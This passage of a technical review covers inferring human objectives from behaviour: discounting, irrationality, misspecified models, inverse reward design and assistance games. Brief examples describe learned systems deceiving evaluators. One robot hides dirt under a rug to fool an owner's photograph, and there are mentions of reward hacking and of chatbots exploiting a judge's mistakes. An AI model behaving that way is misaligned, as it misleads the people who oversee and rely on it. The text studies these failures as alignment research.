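The same reward can therefore lead to three kinds of behaviour. A resolute person keeps to her original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. To infer a person's reward, the observer has to know which kind she is as well as how she discounts.

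Even that isn't enough to work out what an exponential discounter with the same reward should do. Suppose we know the person is naive and Boltzmann-rational, and we see her buy memberships and usually go home. The rewards above explain this, and so do rewards of +1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit, which would describe someone who likes owning the card and dislikes the gym. Under both sets of rewards, she values buying at 1 and exercising at −1 when she chooses, so her choice probabilities are the same. But a system that discounts exponentially, with a factor of 0.9, would send her home under the second set and have her exercise under the first, where the benefit is worth 27 at the gym and the effort −16.

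Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, whenever the person and the system give different weights to a reward one step away. Every reward then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the person but a different best policy for the system. A system that discounted future rewards exactly as she does would not need to distinguish between the two rewards, but it would also buy memberships and leave them unused, as she does.

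## What must be assumed about the person whose behaviour is observed?

The observer in the last example already knew how the gym member discounted, that she was naive, and what kind of mistakes she made. A real observer has to learn these facts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how well she pursues it, however much of it the observer sees.

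### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy is

π = p(R)

and the observer sees only π. To give the observer every advantage, they assume that he already knows what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce it exactly.

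Every reward is compatible with the person's behaviour under some planner, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy she actually follows. The observer is like someone who is told that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to name the first. Amin and Singh's experimenter could learn more by changing the maze, but only because Amin and Singh assumed that the agent acts optimally. Without that assumption, the observer can't identify her reward even when he already knows how she would behave in every maze.

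Suppose the gym member always buys a membership and then goes home. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three readings in the table degenerate, and most people would give the fourth.

| Reading | How she chooses | What she wants | What a system serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | By fixed habit, whatever the rewards | Nothing, since every action earns 0 | Anything at all |
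| Fully greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever she in fact does | Buy memberships and go home |
| Perfectly perverse | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 otherwise | Avoid whatever she does |
| Naive | Gives too much weight to the near future | The benefit of exercise | Exercise |

All four readings predict her behaviour perfectly, so no record of it can favour one over another.

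A system that has to act for her might try to limit the damage by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this achieves. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward. The reason is short. Take the reward R under which the worst regret, M, occurs. Its negative, −R, is also compatible with her behaviour, and whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. So for any policy,

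regret under R + regret under −R = best return under R − worst return under R = M

and at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more. With one state, two actions worth +1 and −1, and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the wrong action costs 20 points. A system that doesn't know which action is which can toss a coin at every step, which costs 10 points either way, and it can't guarantee anything better.

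This is a worst case, and we don't have to treat every reward as equally likely. But any reason to treat some as unlikely has to come from something other than the observed behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. The perverse reading looks contrived, so one might expect simplicity to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reading by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

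1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. Each degenerate reading consists of that program and a line or two more. The greedy one, for example, adds "give 1 point for the action this program outputs, and take the action with the most points".
3. The degenerate readings are therefore about as short as any reading can be.

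They also show that for every reading of a person's behaviour, including the correct one, there is another, about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of the naive gym member's reward and another inside her planner leaves her behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct account of human motives is the single character 0 and every other account is very long. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, which can express basic steps such as flipping a sign or picking a maximum in a few symbols. This seems fair, because a language that made the correct account unusually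 short would need that account built into it.

Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate readings among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each of these readings puts nearly all its complexity into one of the two. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three readings, but it would admit hybrids, such as a person who is greedy in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest.

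Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct reading is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from it. They support this with examples such as anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases has to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, so the account depends on who gives it, and the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

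The conjecture is open to doubt. If a brain contains something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for its behaviour may well use both, and the correct reading would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. Even so, they would only tie on simplicity. The mirror image would also remain, because that result does not depend on how complex people are.

### Normative assumptions

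People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, include beliefs about which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. The philosopher David Hume argued that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without some further premise, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of this.

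In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

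We could watch Alice in a game where she knows Bob's cards. That would usually settle what she wants, but only because we assume that she wants the same thing in both games and isn't perverse. We could also look at how she reaches her decision. If she calculates odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, she seems to be after the money. But we would need to know which part of the calculation represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and we can't read that directly from her brain.

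When a customer buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, she may want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. If the system that showed her the advertisement assumes she wants the product, it will count the manipulation as serving her interests.

In practice, every method starts with some behavioural model. The Boltzmann model, for instance, assumes that people choose better options more often, which excludes the perverse reading. This normative assumption is plausible, but the practical question is how much harm it does when it is somewhat wrong.

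### A wrong discount factor and a wrong noise level

Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.5 per step can have an item worth 1 now or an item worth 5 in three steps. She values the later item at 5 × 0.5³ = 0.625, so she takes the first. An observer knows that the first item is worth 1 but assumes that her discount factor is 0.9. He reasons that the later item, worth x, must satisfy

x × 0.9³ < 1,

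so x is less than 1.37. If a system that uses this estimate can later get her either that item or another one worth 2, both at once, it will choose the one worth 2 and lose her 3 points. More data won't help. If she makes the same choice a thousand times, the observer only becomes more confident in the wrong estimate.

Misjudging how often she makes mistakes is less serious. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational and chooses A over B 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that A is worth 2 points more than B. If β is really 2, the gap is 1 point, and if it is 0.5, the gap is 4. The error multiplies every reward by the same positive factor, so A still ranks above B and the best policy doesn't change.

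This holds only if the observer is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose the person chooses A over B carefully, with β = 2, and C over D in a hurry, with β = 0.5. She picks A 88% of the time and C 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both choices infers reward gaps of 2 and 1, when the true gaps are 1 and 2. A system that relies on these estimates would give her A with D, even if she could have B with C, which she would prefer.

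Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the observer assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly as long as his only error is in the value of β. Any other error can make that ranking wrong. They prove the same result for the model that favours flexible plans, which has a similar setting for how much a person varies her actions. If the observer assumes that she acts optimally, any error can make the ranking wrong.

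### How far small errors spread

Guaranteeing an exactly correct ranking is a demanding standard. Since no behavioural model will ever be perfect, it would be enough if a nearly correct model led to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that this does not always happen, but gives conditions under which it does.

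In Hong and colleagues' example of failure, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her reward has one parameter, θ, and she likes low numbers if θ is close to 0 and high numbers if it is close to 1. Her θ is close to 0, but she vastly overrates a sliver of numbers next to 1. The sliver is so narrow that a model which omits this quirk describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But if the only choice on record falls in the sliver, the observer will conclude that θ is close to 1, which is as wrong as possible. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, someone could construct such a quirk for any record of behaviour. However, the quirk has to lie exactly where the data fall, which they consider unlikely in practice.

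Their positive result limits the average squared error in the estimated parameter:

average of (estimated θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed model is from the person's real policy. It is the extra log loss, the penalty used to train reward models, from predicting her choices with the model instead of her own policy. If D halves, so does the limit on the squared error.

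With plenty of data, the observer chooses the θ that best predicts the person's choices. Nothing predicts those choices better than the person's own policy, so the true θ predicts them worse than the chosen θ by at most D. The constant c measures how quickly predictions get worse as θ moves away from the best fit. If they get worse quickly, the true θ must be close to the chosen one.

The result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become attractive again. For example, if a person prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a small navigation problem that breaks this condition, because going up is the best move when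 θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The result also requires that a single θ fits the data best, which assumes away the ambiguities described in the previous section.

For a misjudged discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most proportional to the error, but this bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89, it allows D to be as high as 3.6. By comparison, D is only 1.6 for a model that predicts one action with 99% confidence when the person is choosing by coin toss. The theory therefore shows that better models eventually lead to better rewards, but gives little indication of how good a model has to be.

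The experiments used three small grid worlds in which a simulated person could try to reach a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearer stopping point, and 30% of moves went astray. An observer estimated the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, and others discounted the future too heavily. In every layout, when D was small, so was the error in the observer's estimate.

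Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then estimated the pad's position from the program's flights using a series of behavioural models, which ranged from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The error shrank as the model got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the researchers had to estimate only one number, and each model in the series was a direct step towards the right one. Researchers who revise a theory of human behaviour can't be sure that each change makes it more accurate.

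Skalse and Abate reach a much gloomier conclusion. They measure the error in a learned reward from 0, where the learned reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, to 1, where it reverses that ranking. They prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

The chain of start, middle and goal shows how such a small error can do this. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 always walks to the goal, but the observer assumes her factor is 0.89. One shaped reward that fits her behaviour under that assumption gives 89 points for entering the middle state, −11 for each step of waiting there, and −99 for entering the goal. With a factor of 0.89, walking to the goal is worth 89 − 0.89 × 99 = 0.89, so it is still the best plan. A system that uses her real factor of 0.9 calculates 89 − 0.9 × 99 = −0.1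 and never leaves the start.

Much of the disagreement comes from how many rewards the observer considers. The failure in the chain requires rewards about a hundred times as large as the true reward for reaching the goal. It can't occur in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, because everything except one number is already known. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward is unrealistic in most applications, that log-concavity is obscure, and that two rewards can have similar numbers and still lead to very different behaviour. These criticisms of the theorem are fair, but an observer with good reason to consider only a few simple rewards is much safer than the worst case suggests.

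Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the record of a person's behaviour, rather than in the model of it. For any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, they prove that tiny errors in the record can lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof relies on people who hardly care about the outcome. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.01 points, a person picks the better option 50.25% of the time, and a record that shows 49.9% makes the worse option look better. On their scale this is a complete reversal, although the options differ by only 0.01 points. They agree that such rewards are unlikely.

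### When irrational behaviour reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Starting from a program that plans optimally, they altered one part at a time. Some of the resulting simulated people were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over events. Others weighed losses more heavily than gains, or cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. An observer who knew each person's bias then estimated their reward from a short record of their behaviour.

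In 20 randomly generated problems, every type of bias except the unequal weighting of gains and losses could make the estimates better than they were for a rational person. The comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and extreme strengths often made the estimates worse, so it does not show how biases usually affect the estimates.

A bias helps an observer infer the reward when it makes behaviour depend more on that reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed. From watching them, the observer gained about as much information as from narrowing the four rewards to two.

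These benefits depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour instead, the estimates were sometimes worse than if he had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer then concludes that the larger one can't be worth much more to her. If he started with 64 equally likely possibilities for her rewards, he could easily give the true one a probability below 1 in 64.

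In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias clearly improved the observer's inferences, even if he misjudged its strength. The same is true of the woman who took 1 now over 5 in three steps. If the observer realises that she is short-sighted but puts her discount factor at 0.6 instead of 0.5, he concludes that the later item is worth less than 4.63. That limit is still too low, but it is much closer to 5 than 1.37 was. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They haven't tested this on real people, who have a mixture of biases.

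### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn the planner itself instead of choosing a bias from a list. Shah and colleagues attempted this in 2019 with demonstrations from a range of similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and that Shah and colleagues blamed their neural network, which was more brittle than an exact planning algorithm.

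Better networks may therefore improve the results, but they would still need normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that an observer might use. He can assume the person is close to noisily rational, start from that model, and adjust it to fit the data. Or he can learn the planner from tasks where he already knows the reward. For example, if he knows what money is worth to the woman, he can offer her various sums at various delays and find her discount factor is 0.5. When she then chooses an item worth 1 now over another item three steps away, he will know that the later item could be worth up to 8. This works only if she discounts other things the same way she discounts money, which her choices about money can't establish.

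### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A person can also misjudge an option because she doesn't know what it involves. Hong and colleagues mention people who steer a robotic arm without understanding its controls, so the robot infers the wrong goal from their movements. In reward learning from comparisons, the evaluator may not know what the system did, as when an annotator rates a summary without reading the original document.

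Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot judges it by a photograph of the room. A clean floor is worth 10 to her, and dirt swept under the rug is worth 2. Hiding the dirt lets the robot finish early, which is worth 1 more. The robot can also clean properly and then lift the rug for the camera, which wastes time worth 0.5. Unless it lifts the rug, she can't tell a clean floor from hidden dirt, so she goes by how likely she thinks each is. A trusting owner puts the chance of a clean floor at 90%, and a suspicious one at 50%.

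| What the robot does | True value | Trusting owner's estimate | Suspicious owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans properly | 10 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Sweeps the dirt under the rug | 3 | 10.2 | 7 |
| Cleans, then lifts the rug | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The trusting owner ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. A reward model that fits her comparisons perfectly will train the robot to hide dirt, which loses 7 points. The suspicious owner's comparisons train it to lift the rug every time, which loses only 0.5 points but is still worse than simply cleaning. Both owners are honest and consistent. The behavioural model is wrong because it treats their comparisons as judgements of what the robot did rather than of what they believed it did.

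An observer who knows what the suspicious owner believes can correct for this. She values a clean-looking photograph at 6 and a floor she knows to be clean at 10, so if h is the value of hidden dirt,

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × h = 6

and h is 2. The observer has learned how she feels about something she never knowingly saw, and he can penalise the robot for it if he has a record of where the dirt went. But if he wrongly assumes that she is 90% sure the floor is clean, the same calculation gives h = −30.

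Even correct knowledge of her beliefs may not be enough to infer her values. If the robot can hide dirt under the rug or in an air vent, and she always thinks the two equally likely, her judgements reveal only the average value she places on them. She would give each photograph the same rating whether she valued both at 2 or valued the rug at 4 and the vent at 0.

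## Which methods estimate an objective from behaviour, and how well do they work?

So far the observer has worked out one or two unknown numbers by hand from a few choices. Practical methods estimate rewards with many terms from longer records of behaviour. Each method assumes a behavioural model, and its estimate can be wrong if that model is wrong. The methods differ in the evidence they use and in what they return.

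| Method | Evidence | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Complete courses of action | Better courses are exponentially more likely | One reward |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Choices or courses of action | A behavioural model, and a starting probability for each reward | A probability for each reward |
| Active preference queries | Answers to questions that the system picks | The same | The same, from fewer answers |
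| Inverse reward design | A reward that a designer wrote, and the setting she wrote it for | Her reward works well in that setting | A probability for each reward |
| Assistance games | Whatever the person does while the machine helps her | A model of how she acts when she has help | A policy for helping her |

### Fitting a single reward

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning dates from a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The observer first lists features that might matter, such as how long a walk takes and how much grass it crosses. The reward for a walk is a weighted sum of its features, and the method has to find the weights. It applies the Boltzmann formula to whole walks instead of single steps:

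probability of a walk = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all possible walks

The program guesses some weights, calculates how much of each feature a person with those weights would encounter on average, and compares these averages with the record. If the real person crosses less grass than predicted, the program lowers the weight on grass and tries again. It stops when the predicted averages match the recorded ones.

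Suppose a woman can walk home by three routes that differ only in crossing 0, 1 or 2 squares of grass, and over many days she crosses half a square on average. Different patterns of choices fit this average, such as splitting her walks evenly between the first two routes. The method picks the most evenly spread pattern, the one with maximum entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the average. In that pattern, she takes the three routes 62%, 27% and 12% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of −0.83 per square.

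The method returns one set of weights even when the record contains no information about some of them. If none of the routes crosses lava, any weight on lava fits equally well, and the program may return the value it started with. The output does not show that this number is arbitrary while the weight on grass is well supported.

### Keeping several rewards in play

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by giving every candidate reward a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities he assigns before seeing any behaviour. He multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that reward would have done what this person did, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

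Suppose an observer wants to know how much more a woman values tea than coffee, and considers three possible answers, +1, 0 and −1, equally likely. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and she chooses tea twice.

| Tea's advantage | Prior | Chance of choosing tea once | Chance of choosing it twice | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
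| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The three chances of choosing tea twice add up to 0.857, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Two cups of tea are weak evidence, so the observer puts the chance that she would choose tea next time at only 62%. After ten teas in a row, the probability of +1 would be about 98%.

That confidence depends on the list of candidates. If tea's real advantage is 3, the observer will become almost certain that it is 1, because 1 is the closest value he allowed. The method is also slow for behaviour that involves planning. For each candidate reward, the program has to work out how a person with that reward would plan before it can calculate how likely the observed route is, so programs usually examine only a sample of the possible rewards.

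### Choosing what to ask

An observer who can ask questions can seek information directly instead of waiting for informative behaviour. He can measure his uncertainty by its entropy, which is 1.58 bits for three equally likely candidate objectives. For each possible question, he calculates how much each answer would reduce the entropy and averages these reductions, weighting each by how likely he thinks the answer is. He then asks the question with the largest average.

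In the tea example, asking the woman to choose one cup reduces the entropy by only 0.11 bits on average, because she often picks the drink she likes less. He could instead ask her to choose between five days of tea and five days of coffee. If the values of the cups add up, tea's advantage is +5, 0 or −5, and she will hardly ever choose against a real preference. The expected reduction is then 0.63 bits, almost six times as much. But this calculation relies on the behavioural model. If she gets bored with the same drink, five cups aren't worth five times as much as one, and the question is less useful than calculated.

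The observer also needs a model of what she is comparing. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment described earlier, the usual model credited the top of the ladder with value that really belonged to the key. Van Roy describes a correction that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores a clip by the rewards it contains plus V, the return that the person expects from the point where the clip stops:

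score of a clip = sum of its rewards + V(final state)

In the earlier chain of start, middle and goal, entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. One clip shows a move from the start to the middle, and another shows a robot waiting at the start. Neither clip contains any reward, but the first ends in a state with a value of 10 and the second in a state with a value of 9, so the person prefers the first clip 73% of the time. The usual model can fit this preference only by adding a point of reward for the move itself. The corrected model can fit it using the rewards expected after each clip ends, and it learns both the rewards and V from the same choices.

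### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward is also a form of behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the reward a designer writes as evidence about her objective rather than as its definition. She chose a reward that made the robot behave well in the settings she had in mind, so it is informative about those settings but may be uninformative about settings she never considered.

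They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to better behaviour, by her true objective, in the training environment:

probability of writing reward W if the true objective is R ∝ exp(β × return, by R, of the behaviour that W produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then makes three calculations:

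1. For each reward she could have written, it works out how a robot would behave in the training environment.
2. For each candidate objective, it scores all these behaviours and calculates how likely she was to write the reward that she did write.
3. It multiplies these probabilities by the prior and rescales them, as in the tea example.

Suppose Alice trains a robot on a map where the direct route to a target crosses one square of grass, and a detour over dirt loses 1 point because it takes longer. She can write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot round, or ignores it, which sends the robot straight across. She writes the penalty. If her true objective deducts 2 points for crossing grass, the detour is better by 1 point, and with β = 1 she would write the penalty 73% of the time. If it deducts nothing, the detour is worse by 1 point, and she would write the penalty 27% of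 the time. Starting from equal priors, the robot computes a 73% probability that she minds grass.

The training map has no lava. Suppose the robot considers lava values of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. Lava's true value doesn't affect how well any reward works in training, so all three values remain equally likely, whatever number Alice's program assigns to lava. On a new map, the robot could save 2 points by driving over one square of lava.

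| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −8 | 2 | 12 | 2 | −8 |
| Around it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has to plan cautiously as well as represent its uncertainty, because a robot that maximises the average reward across the possible reward functions still drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample reward functions according to their probabilities and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, which here goes around the lava.

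However, the worst case depends on which reference point we score as zero. The table measures both routes against going around. If we instead measure them against crossing the lava, crossing scores 0 in every column and going around scores 8, −2 and −12. The worst case is now −12 for going around and 0 for crossing, so the cautious robot drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the best in their tests was the average of what the robot encounters in training. This makes the robot prefer routes that resemble its training, which works as long as such a route exists.

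The second calculation takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One considers only a sample of those rewards. The other runs her reward in the training environment, records the resulting behaviour, and applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is larger if the robot's model assumes she is a more reliable designer.

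### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The true objective was to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often the robot touched lava when it used inverse reward design and when it took the written reward literally.

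In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensors identified terrain directly. One version tested for side effects by including lava, a terrain type that never occurred in training. The other tested for reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor works perfectly in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

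In the two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The simulated designer either fitted a reward to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, or trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned a reward to each type.

Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They avoided it reliably in the simpler versions and did nearly as well when the designer had fitted the reward to the raw numbers. Both kinds of robot did much worse with the classifier, which had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. The literal robot then drove straight to the lava. The robot using inverse reward design had more trouble estimating its uncertainty because the classifier had already discarded part of the evidence.

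The researchers wrote the true objective themselves, and no human designer took part. They chose the written reward at random in the simpler versions and set it themselves in the harder ones. The results therefore show that the method works when its assumptions about designers hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic errors, which their model leaves out. The true objective must also be close to one of the candidates, which were all weighted sums of features here. If the robot saw only the colour of each square as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants.

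But this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Mindermann and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 as active inverse reward design. Their system picks the set of candidate rewards with the largest expected information gain, then asks a person which one leads to the best behaviour in a training environment.

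*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questions to environments that the robot meets after training. The robot collects a batch of them and asks the same question about each, since a reward that works well in one may fail in another. Until it has learned enough, it plans for the worst case or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average reward. Liampas reports that in tests on 12 × 12 grids, the method was more accurate and efficient than the earlier methods and adapted quickly to new features. Liampas knew the true reward and used it to compute the best possible behaviour for comparison. These small simulations give little evidence of how well people could answer such questions about a complicated system.

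### Helping while learning

The methods so far estimate an objective and then hand it to a planner. In an assistance game, the person and the machine instead act together and share a reward that depends on a quantity θ, such as a recipe or a building plan, that only the person knows. Both try to maximise the expected return from this reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the person's action and b is the machine's. The machine can base b on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ. Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed them as an approach to learning objectives. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that he regards inverse reward design as another example of an assistance game.

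The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a robot that adopts a person's reward as its own may learn to drink coffee rather than make it. In the game, the robot shares the person's reward instead, so it does well when she gets her coffee.

The game also gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose a machine has to serve the woman in the tea example, and she will answer correctly if it asks which drink she wants. Before it has seen any choices, serving tea is worth no more on average than serving coffee. Asking first gains it 1 point in the one case in three where she prefers tea by 1, an average gain of 0.33, so it should ask if interrupting her loses fewer than 0.33 points. After she has chosen tea twice, asking helps only if she prefers coffee, and the average gain from asking falls to 0.08.

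A person demonstrating a task has a reason to teach the robot, even if she does the task less efficiently. If she walks straight to her favourite place, the robot learns little about her second favourite. Walking past both takes a little longer but shows the robot more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns designers to expect such teaching, because a method that assumes expert demonstrations will misread it. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), another survey, notes that people may find it harder to teach a task in the best way than to do it well, since a teacher must also consider how the robot learns.

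### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant can both place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Together they earn 1 point for each action that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

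A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at first because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

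Their own algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The predictions change as the person builds. For example, if the assistant makes the walls too high and the person breaks one block, the assistant removes others at the same height.

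The assistant learned by working with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a model of human behaviour. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Four illustrate the differences. The prediction error is the average log loss on the actions of people who built alone, and lower is better.

| Model | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
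|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner similar to a chess program | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first two models build far too efficiently. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others, and the first two produced the worst assistants. Imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, so the simulated person falls behind. The researchers chose the model that combines imitation with planning.

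A simulated person building a house alone needed 245 actions. With an assistant trained to predict what people do next, similar to a program that autocompletes code, the person needed 240. After that assistant was trained further to imitate a human assistant, the number was 241. The assistance-game assistant reduced it to 179 and built about 26% of the house itself.

In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. They were not told which assistant they had. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone.

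This study is the strongest evidence here that a machine can infer a complicated goal from a real person's behaviour and act on it. But the experimenters gave every participant a blueprint showing exactly what to build, so the study doesn't test how such an assistant would cope with someone who is still deciding what they want. It also doesn't compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

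### Language models as assistants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards a chatbot for a single highly rated reply. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages it from asking what the user means, since a question may get a lower rating than a confident guess. They propose training chatbots in an assistance game instead. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the chatbot would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. Asking a question early would then raise the chatbot's reward if it led to a better result.

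They also expect less deception, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool a judge who can read the task description. For a programming assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. They haven't tested this plan. The score in the Minecraft game came directly from the blueprint, but a chatbot's score would come from the judge's reading of a written description. That reading is another proxy, and a chatbot could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

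### Two reward models from the same data

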